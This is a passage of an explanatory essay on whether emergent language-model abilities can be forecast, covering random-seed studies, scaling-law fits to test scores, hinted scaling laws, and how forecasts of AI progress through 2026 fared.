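Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps in ordinary language models. They studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters from the Pythia family, which *PolyPythias* (2025) had extended to ten seeds at each of five sizes. In one task, the model reads a string of numbers, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten seeds learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but at different points in training.

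In one training run of a 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the right token stayed near zero for most of training and then rose quickly to about 0.6. At the same time, some attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on particular tokens. One learned to attend to the previous token, and another to the token to be copied.

To test whether these changes caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version of the model saved just after the jump into the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the gain. They found further support in artificial tasks for which they knew the correct attention pattern in advance. On one, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, but learned the task in under 1,000 when they pushed its attention toward the correct pattern.

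This is good evidence of a sudden change inside a model, and it makes Amodei's phrase "circuits snapping into place" somewhat more concrete. It doesn't rule out the slow climb he described, because a model could improve from one in a million to one in a thousand before the visible jump, and both probabilities would look like zero on a graph. Baherwani and colleagues also measured each task on a single prompt. They report that different prompts for the same task become solvable at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise less sharply.

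### How literal the weather comparison is

In experiments with random seeds, Zhao and colleagues' Qwen runs had much the same training loss but different abilities. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an essay accompanying Baherwani and colleagues' paper, notes that Pythia models of the same size also reached similar losses while their abilities varied greatly. In these cases the average is predictable, but the best available forecast for a single run is a probability. Weather forecasters similarly run many simulations and report a chance of rain, because small differences in today's atmosphere can lead to very different weather later. The plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, concludes that a single model can't be trusted to show what a given size is capable of.

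So far this literal reading applies only to small or partly retrained models and mostly simple tasks. Baherwani and colleagues' models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and they leave open whether their findings extend to larger models or more sophisticated abilities. Differences between seeds also tend to shrink as models grow. At 10 percent MMLU questions, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored consistently around or above 25 percent, while the smaller model's results split between seeds. The essay's explanation is that larger models have more attention heads, and so more chances for one of them to find the right pattern. The grammar task is an exception, because the split appeared only in the larger models.

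Luck may therefore have had little to do with what surprised Amodei about GPT-3. A model trained from another random seed might well have learned to write Python too, and his team would have been just as surprised. When nearly every training run produces an ability, the outcome no longer varies like the weather on a particular day, but researchers still have to predict how large a model must be for that to happen.

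## Whether a particular ability can be forecast

OpenAI had already forecast a specific ability when Amodei told Patel that such abilities are very hard to predict. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published five months before the interview, describes two predictions the company made while GPT-4 was still training.

In one forecast, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It fitted a scaling law to models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the prediction was accurate.

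The other prediction was for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. If p is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem, the average of −ln p over many problems falls roughly as a power law as training compute increases. OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems because it could estimate p only for problems that even the small models solved occasionally. It then sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

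This was a forecast of a specific ability, but it covered only problems that small models could sometimes solve, and a new ability would show up on the problems they never solve. The forecast was also of the average logarithm of the success rates, which doesn't determine the average success rate. For example, two problems with success rates of 100 and 1 percent have the same average logarithm as two problems at 10 percent each, but the first pair has an average success rate of about 50 percent and the second has one of 10 percent.

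OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed a downward trend on a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking when, by luck, a good bet lost or a bad one won. Earlier models had done worse on the test as they got bigger, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline instead of an improvement.

### Why test scores resist prediction

Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2023 "mirage" paper, later studied why test scores are so much harder to predict than loss. He, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). For each question, they traced the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

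On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability that models assigned to the right answer tracked computing power closely (a correlation above 0.75) on about 90 percent of questions. But a multiple-choice test compares only the listed options. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one, the share of questions with a correlation that high fell to 40 percent. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the share further.

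Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because the probabilities of the wrong options also change as models grow. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1 percent and the most likely wrong option 0.5 percent, and a bigger model gives them 5 and 6 percent. The bigger model is five times as likely to produce the right answer, but it now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score would require forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too, which Schaeffer and colleagues think may be possible.

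Switching to the Brier score made some jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, but it did not restore the lost predictability here. This supports Wei's and CSET's doubts that smooth metrics help with forecasting. However, the result concerns single questions, and a test averages over hundreds of them.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether scores on 46 whole tests from an earlier project improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. They did on 18 of the tests, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

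The same test could also behave differently in two projects. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a quiz about everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one project's models but improved steadily in another's. The projects differed in details such as model design and the number of answer options. On a yes-or-no reading test, one set of models showed no trend only because their losses were too close together to reveal one. The 39 percent figure therefore partly reflects how people run these studies, and Lourie and colleagues say better methods may overcome the difficulties.

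Five months later, researchers at Apple got much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the scores on twelve tests with

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is computing power, and A and α are positive constants that differ from test to test. For multiple-choice tests they rescaled Q so that guessing counts as zero. The formula can produce an S-shaped curve. With α set to 0.2 for illustration, a model that scores 0.1 percent would reach about 1, 6, 18, 33, 50 and 65 percent with successive tenfold increases in computing power.

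Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted larger ones with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. But the larger runs used at most 6.7 times as much computing power as the runs in the fit, and the fit left out any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. They therefore showed that one can forecast how fast an ability improves over a limited increase in computing power, once models have that ability. Lourie and colleagues had included cases in which models did not yet have it.

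In their October 2026 follow-up, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, although differences between random seeds produce exceptions. They add that researchers often can't predict those abilities. A developer may therefore know that two models will have the same abilities without knowing what those abilities will be.

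### Finding a signal in models that fail

In 2023, Amodei told Patel that if scaling stopped working, he would suspect the loss was the cause, because the tokens that matter most for high-level programming may be so rare that their signal is "drowned out in the noise". He thought this unlikely to stop progress, but the possibility is a good reason not to expect the loss to forecast such a skill. Two research groups have since looked for a better predictor in models that still fail at a given task.

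In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Arkil Patel (not the podcast host), Reddy and colleagues (2026) had models read expert solutions instead of writing their own. They measured how well a model predicted each token of the solution, for instance by checking whether the expert's token was among its top five guesses. They gave more weight to some tokens, such as rare ones or those where the model was uncertain. A model that can't finish a problem may still recognize many of the right steps.

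They tested this on 18 reasoning models and six hard tests in mathematics, science and programming. They used scores from four tests at a time to learn how to combine their measures, then used the combination to rank the models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the models' real scores was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave 0.36. The same kind of measure helped predict a model's later scores from earlier points in its training, with roughly half the error of existing methods over an 18-fold range of computing power. A good ranking shows which model is better, but not whether any of them will be able to do the task.

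The other group, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), made the tests easier. When models all score zero on a test, there is no trend to extrapolate, so in *Hinted Scaling Laws* they gave models part of the solution as a hint. A model may then score above zero, and its scores with different amounts of help can show how close it is to solving the problem alone.

Their main example is Delphi, a series of models the Marin project trained to study scaling. The loss of these models is about as predictable as Amodei said. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description published with one of the models, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2 percent of the largest model's final loss and used 300 times less computing power than that model. Scores on GSM8K, by contrast, stayed near zero until training reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. When the researchers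 showed each model the solution with half its words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 percent.

More help and more computing power had similar effects, so one formula could describe both:

accuracy = L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

C is the base-10 logarithm of computing power and H is the strength of the hint. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, L and A are the levels where accuracy starts and ends, and the β's are fitted constants. The full version also sets a minimum accuracy for models too weak to show any change. The formula adds the C and H terms, so each unit of hint has the same effect as multiplying computing power by 10^(β₂/β₁). If β₂/β₁ were 3, a model trained with 10²⁰ operations and given one unit of hint would score the same as a model trained with 10²³ operations and given no hint. To make a forecast, the researchers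 fit the formula to small models at many hint levels, then set C to the large model's value and H to zero.

For their best-known forecast, the researchers used a stronger hint than a partial solution. The weaker Delphi models couldn't make much use of text, and those below 10²² operations scored at most 12 percent even when given the start of the solution or all of it. The researchers therefore paired each model with a more capable one that was given the full solution. They combined the two models' predictions to choose each token of the answer, and H set how much weight the more capable model's predictions received.

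This method used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of the 10²³-operation model. Its prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9 percent. A standard curve fitted to the same small models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

The forecast depended on averaging over training runs with different random seeds. Across nine versions of the forecast, the average error was 3.3 points when several runs were available and 10.2 points when most model sizes had only one. This fits the earlier finding that small models of the same size can perform differently by chance.

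Across Delphi and several commercial model families, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The improvement is this large partly because the standard method does badly when it has almost no data. For example, the standard curve based on two small Qwen2.5 models predicted that a larger model would score near 100 percent on a mathematics contest. The larger model scored 12 percent, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

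Van Adrichem and colleagues have the strongest evidence so far that one can forecast an ability from models that lack it, but the models they forecast already existed. Their method needs a test with correct worked solutions, so somebody must already know which ability to look for and how to do the task. Amodei's team could have used it to predict roughly when a model would pass a given Python test, but only if they had thought to prepare that test. The main results also leave out tests on which every model in a family scored zero, so they don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

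### Forecasts with dates

In the same 2023 interview, Amodei forecast when a dangerous ability might appear. He had just told the US Senate that models might enable large-scale biological attacks within two to three years, and Patel asked him to be more concrete. Amodei said that Anthropic had spent about six months with biosecurity experts going through the steps of such an attack. Some steps were easy to find on Google, but others depended on knowledge that was scattered across textbooks or never written down, such as what to change when a lab procedure goes wrong.

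Models mostly failed at those harder steps but sometimes managed them, and newer models did better than older ones. Amodei concluded from this trend that there would be "a real problem" in two or three years. When Patel suggested that a success rate might rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, Amodei agreed and said he had watched GPT-3 learn arithmetic in a similar way. He later added that the forecast wasn't certain and "could be 50-50".

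This conflicts with his weather remark less than it seems to, because he was extending a trend in an ability that models already sometimes showed, as OpenAI had done with HumanEval. He also gave his prediction only even odds.

Anthropic's later decisions fit the timing he predicted. In 2025 the company added stricter safeguards against biological weapons to its strongest model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give an attacker real help, and it kept using such safeguards in 2026. These decisions show that the risk had become credible, but they don't show that a model could guide someone through an attack, because the company took precautions before it had proof. Anthropic was also judging a danger its own chief executive had predicted. His forecast was 50-50, so no single outcome could have shown it to be wrong.

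Public tests give clearer results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for 2025 with the actual results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best model reached 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Forecasts that looked further ahead did worse. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September 2026, and by Epoch AI's figures they had passed 32 percent a full year early. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored his own forecasts and other people's against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events,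 and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts were too cautious by a smaller margin. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the testing organization METR, had a similar experience with software tasks. METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the best model managed tasks of about five hours, and Cotra extended the trend to predict 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that a new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. By summer she also doubted her prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In *Hurtling through 2026*, she describes AI proving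 dozens of theorems but acknowledges that it is ambiguous whether that prediction has failed.

Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027* described very fast progress, and two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on its numerical measures was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

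Even an accurate forecast of a test score may greatly overstate what a model can do at work, because test tasks are tidier than real ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the trend implied tasks 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

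### Gains that pretraining laws don't cover

Forecasters who used only the scaling laws from the 2020 paper would have missed much of what caused these gains. Those laws cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Todd lists three more sources of progress: reinforcement learning, giving a model more computing power while it answers, and software that lets it work as an agent. *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a model whose exam results came mostly from pretraining. By 2026, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models with similar amounts of pretraining could differ widely because of what developers did afterward.

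In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning time. His remark suggests that part of this is predictable too, though only over a limited range. If one tenfold increase in time raised a score from 20 to 50 percent, a second would raise it to 80 and a third to 110, which is impossible. He gave no figures for Anthropic's own tasks, so nobody outside the company can check how closely their scores follow a straight line.

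He also explained why companies train on so many tasks. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things no one had trained it for. He expects the same to happen with reinforcement learning as developers add more kinds of task. If it does, models will again acquire abilities that nobody was measuring, which are the hardest to forecast.

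Amodei's confidence varied with how easily someone can check the work. He expected AI to handle whole programming projects within one or two years, because a computer can test whether code runs. He was a little less sure about AI planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery, though he said the skills models learned on checkable tasks were already carrying over to tasks that can't be checked.

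### Whether the lack of a law means progress could stop

In mid-2024, skeptics argued more broadly that scaling laws measure only how well a model predicts the next word, while users care about what it can do. They said that no law governs when new abilities appear, so a smooth loss curve gives no reason to expect that they will keep appearing. Models might run out of things to learn once their training data contains no new kinds of task. Technological trends can also end without warning, as the growth in airliner speeds did in the 1970s.

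The first part of this argument is right, and Amodei's own distinction supports it. His broader 2026 statements about general capabilities need other evidence.

Averages of abilities can also have trends. Schaeffer and colleagues cite research that found clearer trends in results combined across dozens of tests than in individual ones. Amodei relied on this sort of pattern in 2023, when he told Patel that he saw no area where models were failing to make progress and suspected that "the rising tide will lift all the boats". Such a trend is an observation rather than a law, but it is direct evidence about whether abilities will keep improving.

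Events since 2024 have also gone against the skeptics' expectation. At the start of 2025, Epoch AI's baseline for FrontierMath was 2 percent, or 24 percent with OpenAI's o3 model included. Less than two years later, models could solve nearly all of the test. These gains don't prove that pretraining alone would have been enough, since reinforcement learning and agents contributed, and they don't rule out a future plateau. But the absence of a law was not evidence that a plateau was near, and people who expected a plateau made larger errors over this period than people who extended the trend.
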